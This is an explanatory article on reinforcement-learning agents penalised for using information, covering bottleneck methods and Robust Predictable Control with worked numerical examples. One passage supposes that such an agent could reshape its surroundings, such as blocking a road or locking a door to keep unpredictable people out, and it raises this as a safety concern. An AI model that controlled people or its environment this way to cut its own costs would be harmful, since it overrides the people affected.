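# Information-minimising agents that make their environment predictable

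## What it means for an agent to use few bits

An information-minimising agent is a reinforcement-learning system that is penalised for every bit of information it takes from its observations. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The bit is the unit of information in information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) trained agents with this penalty and found that it changed how the agents behaved as well as what they attended to.

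### Learning to act from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard set-up as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, updates its internal state and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and produces the next observation, along with a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions.

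The state of the environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. In the simplest problems an observation reveals the whole state, and many papers then use "state" and "observation" interchangeably. In other problems the agent can observe only part of the state. For example, an agent in a maze may see only the corridor ahead, and it can have the same view of a door from several places.

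The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight reason to reach the reward sooner. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the episode ends at any given step. The value function gives the discounted reward an agent can expect from a given state under a given policy.

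Nothing in this objective mentions information. An ordinary agent can let its actions depend on every shadow and every flickering pixel, free of charge.

### Measuring information

One bit of information halves the possibilities. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) gives the example of two marbles of unknown colour. Learning that neither marble is blue leaves only outcomes that together had a probability of one quarter. One quarter is two halvings, so the news carries 2 bits.

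Unlikely news therefore carries more bits than likely news. The number of bits in a single outcome of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$, and the usual name for this quantity is surprise. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because each head carries only 0.15 bits and tails, which carry 3.32 bits each, are rare.

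Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the entropy of the one minus the entropy that remains once the other is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports the result. Your uncertainty about the result is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information about it.

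The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions. It is the average extra surprise that someone suffers by expecting distribution $Q$ when the truth is $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Someone who expects a fair coin but gets the 90/10 coin has, on average, 0.53 bits of extra surprise per flip. Someone who expects the 90/10 coin but gets a fair one has 0.74 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters.

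### Counting the bits a policy uses

These quantities measure how much a policy depends on what the agent observes. Suppose an agent repeatedly reaches a junction where the exit is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the agent can see which. A policy of always turning left uses 0 bits, since the observation makes no difference to the action. A policy of always turning towards the exit uses 1 bit. If the agent turns towards the exit nine times in ten, its actions follow a 90/10 distribution for a given exit location and a 50/50 distribution over all visits. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.53 bits, which is also the mutual information between what the agent sees and what it does.

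Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, measure a policy's complexity this way. Their baseline is how often the agent takes each action in the long run, regardless of the situation. Such a baseline is called a prior. It describes what the action, or the agent's internal code, was expected to be before the agent made its observation.

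The count depends on the prior. If the prior at the junction assigns probability 0.9 to "left", the policy that always finds the exit uses an average of 1.74 bits, although the true mutual information is 1 bit. A badly chosen prior can only make the count too high. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore improve the prior during training, which brings the count down towards the mutual information.

At each step, the agent receives its reward minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the bits used. Suppose that finding the exit gives a reward of 1 and that $\lambda$ is 0.5. Always finding the exit takes one bit and scores 0.5. Always turning left also scores 0.5 on average, because it succeeds half the time and uses no bits. The best policy turns the correct way 80% of the time, uses 0.28 bits and scores 0.66. So an agent under an information penalty will make some mistakes that it could have avoided,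 because avoiding them would increase the penalty more than the reward.

Wu and Sims observed the same trade-off in two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a path beside a cliff. As they raised the penalty on information, returns fell and the agents acted from habit over much of the grid. The agents still used bits to fit their actions closely to their position where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, such as near the holes and on the narrow safe path above the cliff.

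Many real tasks require only a tiny fraction of the bits an agent receives. The standard example, from Eysenbach and colleagues, is a car's lane-keeping system, which receives millions of bits from its camera but needs only a few, about the car's orientation in the lane. The clouds, the road signs and the colour of the car ahead can all change without affecting the steering. A raw colour image of one million pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, holds 24 million bits. Suppose the system chooses among eight positions of the steering wheel. If all eight are equally likely, the choice has an entropy of 3 bits, so it can carry at most 3 bits of information about the image. If the wheel stays in one position nine times in ten, and the other seven share the rest equally, the maximum drops to 0.75 bits.

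The policies that Eysenbach and colleagues trained to use few bits still process every observation, but the result may depend on only a few bits of it. When this literature describes an agent as "not looking", it usually means that the observation added little to the agent's code or action beyond what the prior already contained.

### Acting with and without feedback

An agent that uses no bits from new observations is under open-loop control. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines an open-loop controller as one whose actions depend only on the starting state and the time. A closed-loop controller uses the current state at every moment. With a perfect model and no disturbances, the best open-loop and closed-loop controllers behave identically. The textbook then adds wind to a small grid world, which pushes the robot off its path. The open-loop controller's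 fixed list of moves no longer ends at the goal, but the closed-loop policy corrects course and reaches it.

In an example from Murphy, an agent makes two moves, each either up or down. If it goes up first, it lands in one of two places with equal probability. In one place it must then go up to earn 30, and in the other it must go down. The wrong move earns nothing. If it goes down first, it earns 20 whatever it does next. An agent that must choose both moves in advance would earn 15 on average by going up first, so it goes down and earns 20. An agent that can see where it landed before choosing its second move goes up first and always earns 30. Looking gives it exactly 1 bit of information, which raises its earnings by 10.

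In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit more of the system's entropy than the best open-loop control, which uses no observations. In their example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without knowing the state, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty at all. With 1 bit of knowledge, it can flip the system when necessary to guarantee a 0. The theorem covers uncertainty but not reward. It implies that when actions alone can't remove enough uncertainty, the controller must gather at least one bit for each additional bit of entropy it removes.

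### Four ways to need fewer bits

An agent under an information cost has four ways to lower its bill.

An agent can use few bits by ignoring detail, as the lane-keeping system does when it discards information about the clouds. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats this selective attention as a practical necessity, because an agent's sensors and memory usually hold more information than it can process.

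An agent can use fewer bits by predicting instead of looking, because it can often predict most of what it is about to see from what it knew a moment ago. A car that was in the middle of its lane, with its wheels straight, will almost certainly be near the middle a tenth of a second later. If the prior for the next step is a forecast made from the present one, the agent needs bits only for departures from the forecast.

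An agent can use few bits by steering towards situations that need little watching, which leaves the environment unchanged. Murphy's two-move problem includes such a choice. If the penalty per bit is more than 10, the agent does better by starting down and collecting 20 than by starting up and using the full bit needed to collect 30. Similarly, a driver can hang back from the car in front, where its exact position matters less.

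An agent can also reshape its surroundings so that they need less watching. Touchette and Lloyd point out that their controller would need no information if it had a stronger kind of action, one that reduces the system's uncertainty by itself. An example is a reset button that sends both states to 0, which the controller can press without checking the state first. Someone who always hangs their keys on the same hook does something similar. The idea is older than the experiments with information costs. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, considered what it would mean for an agent to impose order on its domain so that it could learn more effectively. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, argued that an agent which stays in one world for long can create and maintain regularities as well as discover them. Industry does this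 on a large scale. Gammelli and colleagues describe production lines designed to leave no room for surprises, so that robots can work there with little ability to make decisions, though in that case people chose and made the changes.

In supervised learning, a system learns from labelled examples and can use fewer bits only by ignoring detail. A classifier that sorts a shuffled pile of photographs can't predict the next photograph from the last one, and its answers don't affect which photograph comes next. Eysenbach and colleagues stress that an agent's actions, by contrast, influence the data it will receive. A penalty on information that only simplifies a classifier can therefore change where an agent goes and what it does.

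The objective does not distinguish steering from reshaping. An agent that maximises reward minus a penalty on bits can make its next observation easy to predict by taking a quiet road or by blocking a road to other traffic, and it will prefer whichever leaves it with more reward after the penalty. Whether a trained agent ever reshapes anything depends on the actions available to it, the size of the penalty, and what it could discover in its training environment.

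Which of the four ways trained agents actually use is a factual question, and their safety depends on the answer. An agent that ignores most of its input is less exposed to faulty sensors and attackers, and Eysenbach and colleagues expected an agent that keeps to predictable states to be easier for others to model. Reshaping the environment is more worrying, because people are often the least predictable part of an agent's surroundings, and a penalty per bit doesn't distinguish tidying a shelf from locking a door to keep people out.

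## Compressing each observation separately: the methods of 2019 and 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups built deep reinforcement-learning agents with an information penalty. The penalty gave all of these agents an incentive to ignore detail, but only some also had an incentive to steer towards situations that need few bits, depending on where the penalty entered the training procedure.

### The variational information bottleneck

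To penalise an agent for the information it uses, a designer has to measure that information. For a neural network, the exact mutual information between observations and internal codes is hard to compute, because it depends on how often each code would occur across every observation the agent might meet. The variational information bottleneck, which researchers first developed for classifiers, replaces the exact value with an upper bound that is easy to compute.

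The method splits the policy into two networks. An encoder turns the observation $s$ into a short list of numbers $z$, the agent's internal code, and a decoder chooses the action from $z$. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws the number at random from that curve. Without this noise, the code could store unlimited detail in its decimal places. The program computes each draw as the mean plus the spread times a standard normal random number, so training can adjust the mean and spread by gradient descent.

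The designer also fixes a prior $q(z)$, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The information cost of an observation is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from this prior. Averaged over observations, it equals the true mutual information plus the overcount from a poorly matched prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,q(z))\big] = I(S;Z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)) \ge I(S;Z)$$

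Here $p(z)$ is the distribution of codes across all observations. If the decoder sees only the code, the action can't carry more information about the observation than the code does, so the bound applies to actions too.

Suppose the code is a single number and the agent needs to know whether an exit is on the left or the right, with equal odds. For a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the cost in bits is

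$$\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2}{2\ln 2}$$

If the encoder uses a mean of −1 for "left" and +1 for "right", with a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent's penalty is 1.18 bits, although the fact contains only 1 bit. The penalty falls to zero if the encoder uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both, but the code is then pure noise.

### A penalty in the loss and a penalty in the reward

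Suppose the agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda c(s)$ at every step, where $c(s)$ is the information cost in state $s$. A change to the policy can raise this total by lowering the cost in the states the agent already visits, or by sending the agent to other states. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, derived a training update that does both. They were training an agent to reveal its goal to an observer or to hide it. For an agent that pays for information, their update at step $t$ becomes

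$$\tilde R_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) \;-\; \lambda\,\nabla c(s_t), \qquad \tilde R_t = \sum_{u\ge t}\gamma^{u-t}\big(r_u-\lambda c(s_u)\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. The part with $\nabla c(s_t)$ comes from the training loss, the quantity that each training step reduces, and makes the response to the current state simpler. The part with $\tilde R_t$ makes an action more likely if high rewards and low information costs follow it.

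Putting the penalty only in the loss keeps $\nabla c(s_t)$ but replaces $\tilde R_t$ with the ordinary return. The agent then simplifies its response to each state, but its estimate of future return doesn't include the penalty on bits. If the penalty is in the reward, the value function includes it, and the agent plans to avoid states with high penalties.

For example, a car might choose between a busy road and a quiet one, with a penalty of 1 for each bit of information it uses. The busy road gives a reward of 10, but the car needs 3 bits to get through it, and without them it crashes and gets nothing. The quiet road gives a reward of 8 and needs no bits. If the penalty is only in the loss, the car compares 10 with 8 and takes the busy road. It still uses the 3 bits there, because a crash would lose it 10 and the penalty is only 3. If the penalty is in the reward, the busy road is worth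 7, so the car takes the quiet one.

A penalty in the loss can still affect where an agent goes, but only indirectly. If compression makes the agent clumsy on the busy road, it gets less reward there, and the value function reflects the lower reward.

### Simpler responses: the penalty in the loss only

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) put the information penalty only in the loss. They wanted agents that could handle unfamiliar game levels, so they compressed the state into a code to make the training levels harder to memorise. Their derivation treats the states and actions the agent gathered as a fixed data set, much as in supervised learning, so the estimate of future reward does not include the penalty.

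Noise in the code does more harm in reinforcement learning than in classification, since one random mistake can end an episode before the agent sees what comes next. Igl and colleagues therefore proposed selective noise injection, which turns the noise off while the agent gathers experience and estimates values, and keeps it for part of the policy update.

The method was first tested in a grid world where the agent crosses one, two or three rooms to reach a goal. The layout changes in every episode, so the agent rarely sees the same state twice. An agent using the method solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones. Agents using other standard methods of preventing memorisation solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones.

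They then trained agents on 500 levels of the platform game Coinrun and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. The bottleneck with selective noise beat the best earlier results when combined with two of the standard remedies, weight decay and data augmentation, though each method had only three training runs. Without those remedies, the bottleneck sped up learning but did not prevent overfitting, and test scores fell as training went on.

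### Planning around the cost: the penalty in the reward

*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) used the full two-part update but penalised only information about the agent's goal. In each episode the agent receives a goal, such as its position relative to a target. The encoder takes the state and the goal as input, and the decoder takes the code and the state. The agent can therefore use any amount of detail about its surroundings without penalty, and incurs one only when the goal influences what it does. The penalty applies to $I(A;G\mid S)$, the information that the action carries about the goal once the state is known.

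Such an agent develops default behaviour that suits many goals, and departs from it where the right action depends on the goal. Goyal and colleagues call such a place a decision state. In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at either end of the bar, the decision state is the junction.

The defaults carried over to larger mazes. After training on two rooms, the agent solved mazes of ten small rooms almost every time, while the same algorithm without a bottleneck solved fewer than half. In another task, the agent searched nine rooms for an object. After training on small rooms, it succeeded 81% of the time in larger rooms and 61% in the largest, compared with 56% and 36% without the bottleneck. The same network with the penalty set to zero succeeded 44% and 24% of the time, so the gain came from the penalty. The agent had learned to follow walls in the mazes and to head straight from doorway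 to doorway in the search, habits that work wherever the goal is.

Goyal and colleagues then used the same measurement to draw an agent towards demanding situations rather than keep it away from them. They froze the trained encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states where the encoder used a lot of information, reducing the bonus with repeated visits. In mazes of five rooms the new agent succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 54% for an agent rewarded for curiosity and 0% for one rewarded only for visiting rarely seen states. In mazes of three rooms it did slightly worse than both, succeeding 90% of the time compared with their 95%.

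Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the two-part update to the whole state. A large penalty at the start of training can overwhelm the reward signal, so they began with no penalty and raised it gradually. The agent therefore learned the task first and then learned to discard information it didn't need. Their paper and *InfoBot* both print the modified reward with a plus sign before the information term, although their objectives subtract it. The plus sign matches the formula of Strouse and colleagues, in which a positive coefficient rewards the agent for revealing information.

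They tested whether agents could cope with changed physics. In one task, a cart balances a pole, and the best possible score is 200. The agents trained with pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and pushing forces from 7 to 13. The agent with the bottleneck still scored above 195 with poles up to 6.8 long and forces up to 160. On a simulated humanoid robot with unfamiliar mass and joint damping, the agent with a bottleneck earned an average reward about 30% higher than an agent without one.

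These figures are for a well-chosen penalty on information. On the cart, the number of unfamiliar settings the agent could handle rose as the penalty increased, then dropped sharply once the code had lost too much information. Lu and colleagues also warned that a noisy encoder may occasionally produce an outlying code and make the agent act wrongly, which average scores would not show. The scores also don't measure whether the agents steered towards states that need fewer bits. The objective rewarded such steering, but balancing a pole gives an agent few chances to do so.

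Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, did without an internal code. Their algorithm, MIRACLE, charges for the mutual information between states and actions, and learns the agent's long-run mix of actions as its prior $p(a)$. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \lambda\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a)}\right], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

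where $s'$ is the next state. Because $V(s')$ already has later information costs subtracted from it, an action loses value if it leads somewhere the agent will have to depart from its usual actions. For a given prior, the best policy multiplies the prior probability of each action by $2^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At the junction in the earlier example, where $\lambda$ was 0.5, this rule gives the correct turn four times the weight of the wrong one, which is where the 80% came from.

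The learned prior matters most when the penalty is large. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, in effect has a fixed prior that treats all actions as equally likely, so a large penalty pushes it towards random actions. With a learned prior, the agent is instead pushed towards the actions that work best when it doesn't know the state. In a grid world with the goal in a corner, for example, it generally moves towards that corner.

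Leibfried and Grau-Moya compared the two algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each. MIRACLE's best reward during training was clearly higher on five of the tasks. The largest improvement was on a four-legged robot called Ant, although one of the ten Ant runs deteriorated late in training. They noted that the method won't always help, because it favours actions close to those the agent has taken before.

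### Where this line stands in 2026

Wu and Sims added MIRACLE's objective to SARSA, a much simpler algorithm that can store the value of every action in every state in a table. Their only change is to subtract the information penalty from the reward at each step. The agent picks actions according to the resulting values, so this change both simplifies its responses and gives it a reason to avoid states where the penalty is high.

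Wu and Sims present the result as a model of bounded thinking and say that the objective is not new. They add a prediction about reaction time, assuming that the time to act in a state is a fixed delay plus an amount proportional to the KL divergence of the policy in that state from the agent's usual mix of actions. This extends the psychologist William Hick's finding in the 1950s that people's response times rose roughly in line with the information needed to choose a response. Agents penalised heavily for using information still use some beside holes and cliffs, so the model predicts that they react more slowly there. Wu and Sims have not yet fitted the model to human data.

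Wu and Sims also moved each agent through a series of 20 altered grids, with 100 episodes in each. Agents with a low penalty on information lost a lot of reward after each change, but ended up scoring higher on each grid than agents with a high penalty, which lost less. At very high penalties, scores sometimes rose after a change, which Wu and Sims attributed to slow learning still under way. These results are less favourable to compression than the transfer results of 2019 and 2020, because the agents that were better protected against change consistently had lower final scores.

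Other current work adjusts the amount of compression during learning. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, starts with a coarse description of states and actions and refines it once the remaining learning error is as small as the error due to the coarseness. Lu and colleagues instead started with full detail and reduced it. In small problems, Rosas's method reached near-optimal performance while discarding much of the information about states and actions.

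The methods of 2019 and 2020, and that of Wu and Sims, count bits against a prior that does not depend on the information the agent had one step earlier, so they count bits again at every step for facts that have hardly changed. Robust Predictable Control, by Eysenbach and colleagues, replaces the fixed prior with a prediction from the agent's last code and action.

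## Robust Predictable Control: how the method works

Robust Predictable Control (RPC) limits the information an agent takes from a whole sequence of observations. The 2019 and 2020 methods limited it one observation at a time. Eysenbach and colleagues derived the rest of RPC from this change, including the learned prediction, the modified reward and the preference for predictable states.

### One budget for the whole episode

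RPC keeps the encoder, $\phi(z_t\mid s_t)$, and the decoder, now called the high-level policy, $\pi^z(a_t\mid z_t)$. The designer sets a budget $C$, and training looks for the encoder and policy that solve

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(s_{1:\infty};\,z_{1:\infty})\le C$$

Here $s_{1:\infty}$ is the full sequence of states in an episode, and $z_{1:\infty}$ is the full sequence of codes.

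Suppose a road has one of eight equally likely speed limits, and a car's code includes the limit at each of 100 steps. The limit takes 3 bits per step, or 300 bits in total, if we count each observation separately. It takes only 3 bits in total if we count over the whole sequence, because codes after the first add no new information about the limit.

Eysenbach and colleagues again used the variational bound, this time with a prior over entire sequences of codes. They built the prior from one-step predictions:

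$$m(z_{1:\infty}\mid a_{1:\infty}) = m(z_1)\prod_t m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$$

The factor $m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$ is the latent model, a neural network that predicts the agent's next code from its current code and action. The first code has no predecessor, so it keeps the usual fixed prior.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the bits for the episode split into one charge per step:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})-\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le C$$

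The discount factor appears because the episode has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, and an agent uses no bits after the end. (The paper's own version of this constraint pairs the encoder's term for one code with the model's term for the next. Its modified reward pairs the two terms for the same code, as here. Over an episode the difference comes to a factor of $\gamma$ in the weights and the handling of the first code.)

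The average charge at each step has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})}{m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)}\right] = I(S_{t+1};Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t,A_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\,\|\,m)\big]$$

The mutual information on the right measures how much information the new observation adds to the code beyond what could be predicted from the previous code and action. The KL divergence is the amount of overcounting, and it shrinks as the latent model improves.

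The sum of these charges is an upper bound on the information that flows from observations into codes. Eysenbach and colleagues present it as an upper bound on the mutual information between the two sequences, but that can be larger than the sum because an agent's codes also influence its later states. For example, an agent might ignore its observations, pick "left" or "right" as its code at random with equal odds, and walk that way. Its next position reveals the code, so the two sequences share 1 bit, yet the charge is zero if the prior also gives left and right equal odds. The information that flows from observations into codes is the more relevant quantity for an agent that is meant to depend less on what it sees.

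### The charge for a single step

Training enforces the budget by putting a price $\lambda$ on each bit. The agent then maximises a modified reward:

$$\tilde r_t = r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

The term in brackets is the information cost with its sign reversed. According to the paper, this cost penalises the agent for the bits of an observation, except those it predicted one step earlier.

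Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder responds to an observation with a bell curve of mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. Against a fixed prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the charge is

$$\frac{2^2+0.1^2-1-\ln 0.1^2}{2\ln 2}\approx 5.49\text{ bits}$$

Now suppose that the latent model had predicted a mean of 2.05 and the same standard deviation. The charge becomes

$$\frac{(2-2.05)^2}{2\times 0.1^2\times\ln 2}\approx 0.18\text{ bits}$$

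On this step, the latent model gives a count 5.31 bits lower than the fixed prior does. Over 100 such steps, the total would be 549 bits with the fixed prior and 18 bits with the latent model.

These penalties are averages over the random draw of the code. A draw of 2.1 is nearer to the prediction than to the encoder's mean, and the agent gains 0.54 bits. With a draw of 1.9, the agent loses 0.90 bits.

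A confident wrong prediction is expensive. If the model had predicted a mean of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the charge would be 18 bits, over three times what the fixed prior charges. The latent model therefore has to learn how uncertain to be. Let $\sigma$ be the encoder's standard deviation and $e$ the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the predicted mean and the encoder's mean. The model does best with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2+e^2}$, and the average charge is then

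$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\text{ bits}$$

With a typical error of 0.5, a model that allows for its own errors is charged 2.35 bits a step instead of 18.

The number of bits that prediction can save is also limited. Compared with the best possible fixed prior, a perfect latent model saves an average of $I(Z_{t+1};Z_t,A_t)$ bits. This is the information that the current code and action carry about the next code, and it is zero in an environment where each observation is unrelated to the last.

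### The link to bits-back coding

Eysenbach and colleagues compare the refund to bits-back coding, a lossless compression technique. Researchers introduced it in the early 1990s as a thought experiment, and Frey and Hinton later put it into practice. Townsend, Bird and Barber made it work with modern neural networks in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019).

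Suppose a sender and receiver share a model in which each image has a hidden code. To transmit an image, the sender picks a suitable code, sends it, and then sends the details of the image that the code doesn't specify. *Lossless compression with state space models using bits back coding* (2021) explains that this wastes bits by in effect sending the code twice, since a receiver who has decoded the image can work out the code by repeating the sender's procedure.

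Bits-back coding recovers the waste. Many codes would suit the image about equally well, so the sender picks among them at random, and uses other data that is waiting to be sent as the source of randomness. Once the receiver has the image and the code, they can work out which data led to that choice. The sender has then delivered this extra data for free. If $p(z)$ is the shared prior over codes and $q(z\mid s)$ is the distribution from which the sender picks a code for image $s$, the sender spends $-\log_2 p(z)$ bits on the code and gets $-\log_2 q(z\mid s)$ bits back. The net price is

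$$\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)$$

With the encoder as $q$ and the latent model as $p$, this is RPC's information cost.

The earlier example gives the same totals when calculated this way. To send the code to the nearest thousandth, the sender would use an average of 14.18 bits with the fixed prior, or 8.87 bits with the prediction. In both cases 8.69 bits come back, leaving a net 5.49 bits with the fixed prior and 0.18 bits with the prediction. Sending the code to the nearest millionth would add about 10 bits to both the number used and the number that come back. Townsend and colleagues show that this cancellation is general, so the precision of the code doesn't affect the net number of bits.

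The two accounts use the word "back" for different terms of the subtraction. In bits-back coding, the bits that come back are those used to choose the code, while in Eysenbach and colleagues' description they are the bits saved by a good prediction. RPC also sends no message and never reconstructs the observation, so it has no equivalent of the bits that describe the rest of the image. The number of bits counted for the code is still a realistic measure of message length. When Townsend and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits, they needed 1.41 bits per pixel, against 1.39 in theory.

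### What the information cost trains

The same term improves the latent model, simplifies the code and changes where the agent goes. For a car on a busy road, where the typical prediction error is 0.5 and the encoder's standard deviation is 0.1, the term is 2.35 bits per step. It drops to 1.43 bits if the latent model improves and halves its error, or if the encoder makes the code less precise by doubling its standard deviation to 0.2. It drops to 0.16 bits if the car instead moves to a quiet road where the typical error is 0.05.

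Only the term $\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$ matters for training the latent model. Increasing it gives a higher probability to the code that actually came next, which is the ordinary way to train a predictor.

Both parts of the term affect the encoder. The $-\log\phi$ part favours a wide spread, and so a vaguer code, while the $\log m$ part favours codes close to the prediction. Encoding features that change slowly, or that follow from the agent's own actions, therefore adds only a small penalty. Encoding a flickering light adds a large penalty at every step, so the encoder does best to leave it out if it is irrelevant to reward.

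Because the information penalty is part of the reward, the agent also has a reason to choose the quiet road, which saves it about 2.2 bits a step. An agent with the fixed prior of Lu and colleagues would avoid states that need an elaborate code, even if that code hardly changed from one step to the next. An RPC agent can visit such states with little penalty as long as it can predict the code.

### The training loop

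RPC is an actor-critic method, which means that one part of the system chooses actions while another, the critic, estimates how good they are. The critic is a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the discounted sum of modified rewards after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Eysenbach and colleagues built RPC on top of soft actor-critic. The program keeps a memory of past transitions and repeats these steps on batches drawn from it:

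1. Compute the information cost $c_t$ of each transition.
2. Subtract $\lambda c_t$ from the reward.
3. Move the critic's estimate $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards $\tilde r_t+\gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$.
4. Adjust the encoder, latent model and high-level policy to increase $Q(s_t,a_t)+\lambda[\log m(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})-\log\phi(z_t\mid s_t)]$.
5. Raise $\lambda$ if the average cost is above the budget, and lower it if the average cost is below.

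In step 4, the term in brackets is the penalty for the current code, and $Q$ includes future penalties, so one objective trains all three networks. The derivation in the appendix multiplies $Q$ by $\gamma$. Eysenbach and colleagues drop this factor because, they argue, the automatic adjustment of $\lambda$ makes up for it. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the factor changes the weight on $Q$ by only 1%.

The critic sees the full state, because it is needed only in training and the information limit applies only to what reaches the actions. The program can also learn from single transitions, whereas a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, would have to train on longer stretches of experience.

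Step 5 lets the designer set a budget in bits instead of choosing the penalty weight $\lambda$ directly. The right weight depends on the scale of the rewards, which varies from task to task, whereas a budget of 0.3 bits per step means the same thing in every task. The program starts $\lambda$ at one millionth and adjusts its logarithm at a learning rate of 0.0003. Each update changes the logarithm by about that much, so $\lambda$ would need some 46,000 consecutive increases to reach 1, out of a typical training run of 3 million steps. The agent therefore has some time to learn the task before the penalty on information becomes large, as it did with Lu and colleagues' gradual penalty.

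For tasks without images, each network has two layers of 256 units, and the code has 50 numbers. The latent model predicts the change in the code from one step to the next, so a prediction of zero means the code stays the same. Eysenbach and colleagues limited the standard deviations of both the encoder and the model to between 0.1 and 10, so the 0.1 in the examples above is the smallest standard deviation an agent can use.

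### When a new observation changes the code

While observations keep arriving, a trained RPC agent computes each code from the current observation with its encoder, without using its latent model. The latent model's predictions influenced the encoder during training, and a prediction replaces the code if an observation is missing.

Eysenbach and colleagues also derived the best possible encoder. With the price per bit written in, the rule has the same form as the one for MIRACLE's best policy, but the prior is now the latent model's prediction:

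$$\phi^*(z_t\mid s_t)\ \propto\ m(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;2^{\,Q(s_t,z_t)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(s_t,z_t)$ is the value of acting on code $z_t$ in state $s_t$. Suppose a car's latent model gives a probability of 0.9 to the code for "the car ahead keeps its speed" and 0.1 to the code for "the car ahead brakes", and the price is 1 per bit. The car ahead then brakes. If responding is worth 10 more than carrying on, the encoder picks the braking code 99% of the time, at a cost of 3.2 bits. If responding is worth only 1 more, because the car ahead is far away, the encoder picks the braking code 18% of the time and uses 0.04 bits.

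The real encoder can only approximate this rule, because its input is the current state and the rule also requires the previous code and action.

### Self-consistency

Eysenbach and colleagues describe the resulting policy and latent model as self-consistent. The policy visits states where the model predicts well, and the encoder produces codes close to those the model predicted.

Most reinforcement learning with a learned model trains the model to fit what the policy does, without training the policy to suit the model. If the model is faulty, a policy that plans with it may lead the agent to situations where the model's errors make the reward look high. In the published version of the paper, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that self-consistency may help to prevent this, because their method penalises the policy for going where predictions fail.

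Self-consistency also makes open-loop control possible, with a single code representing a whole sequence of actions. The agent chooses an action from its current code, uses the latent model to predict the next code, and repeats these steps without any new observations.

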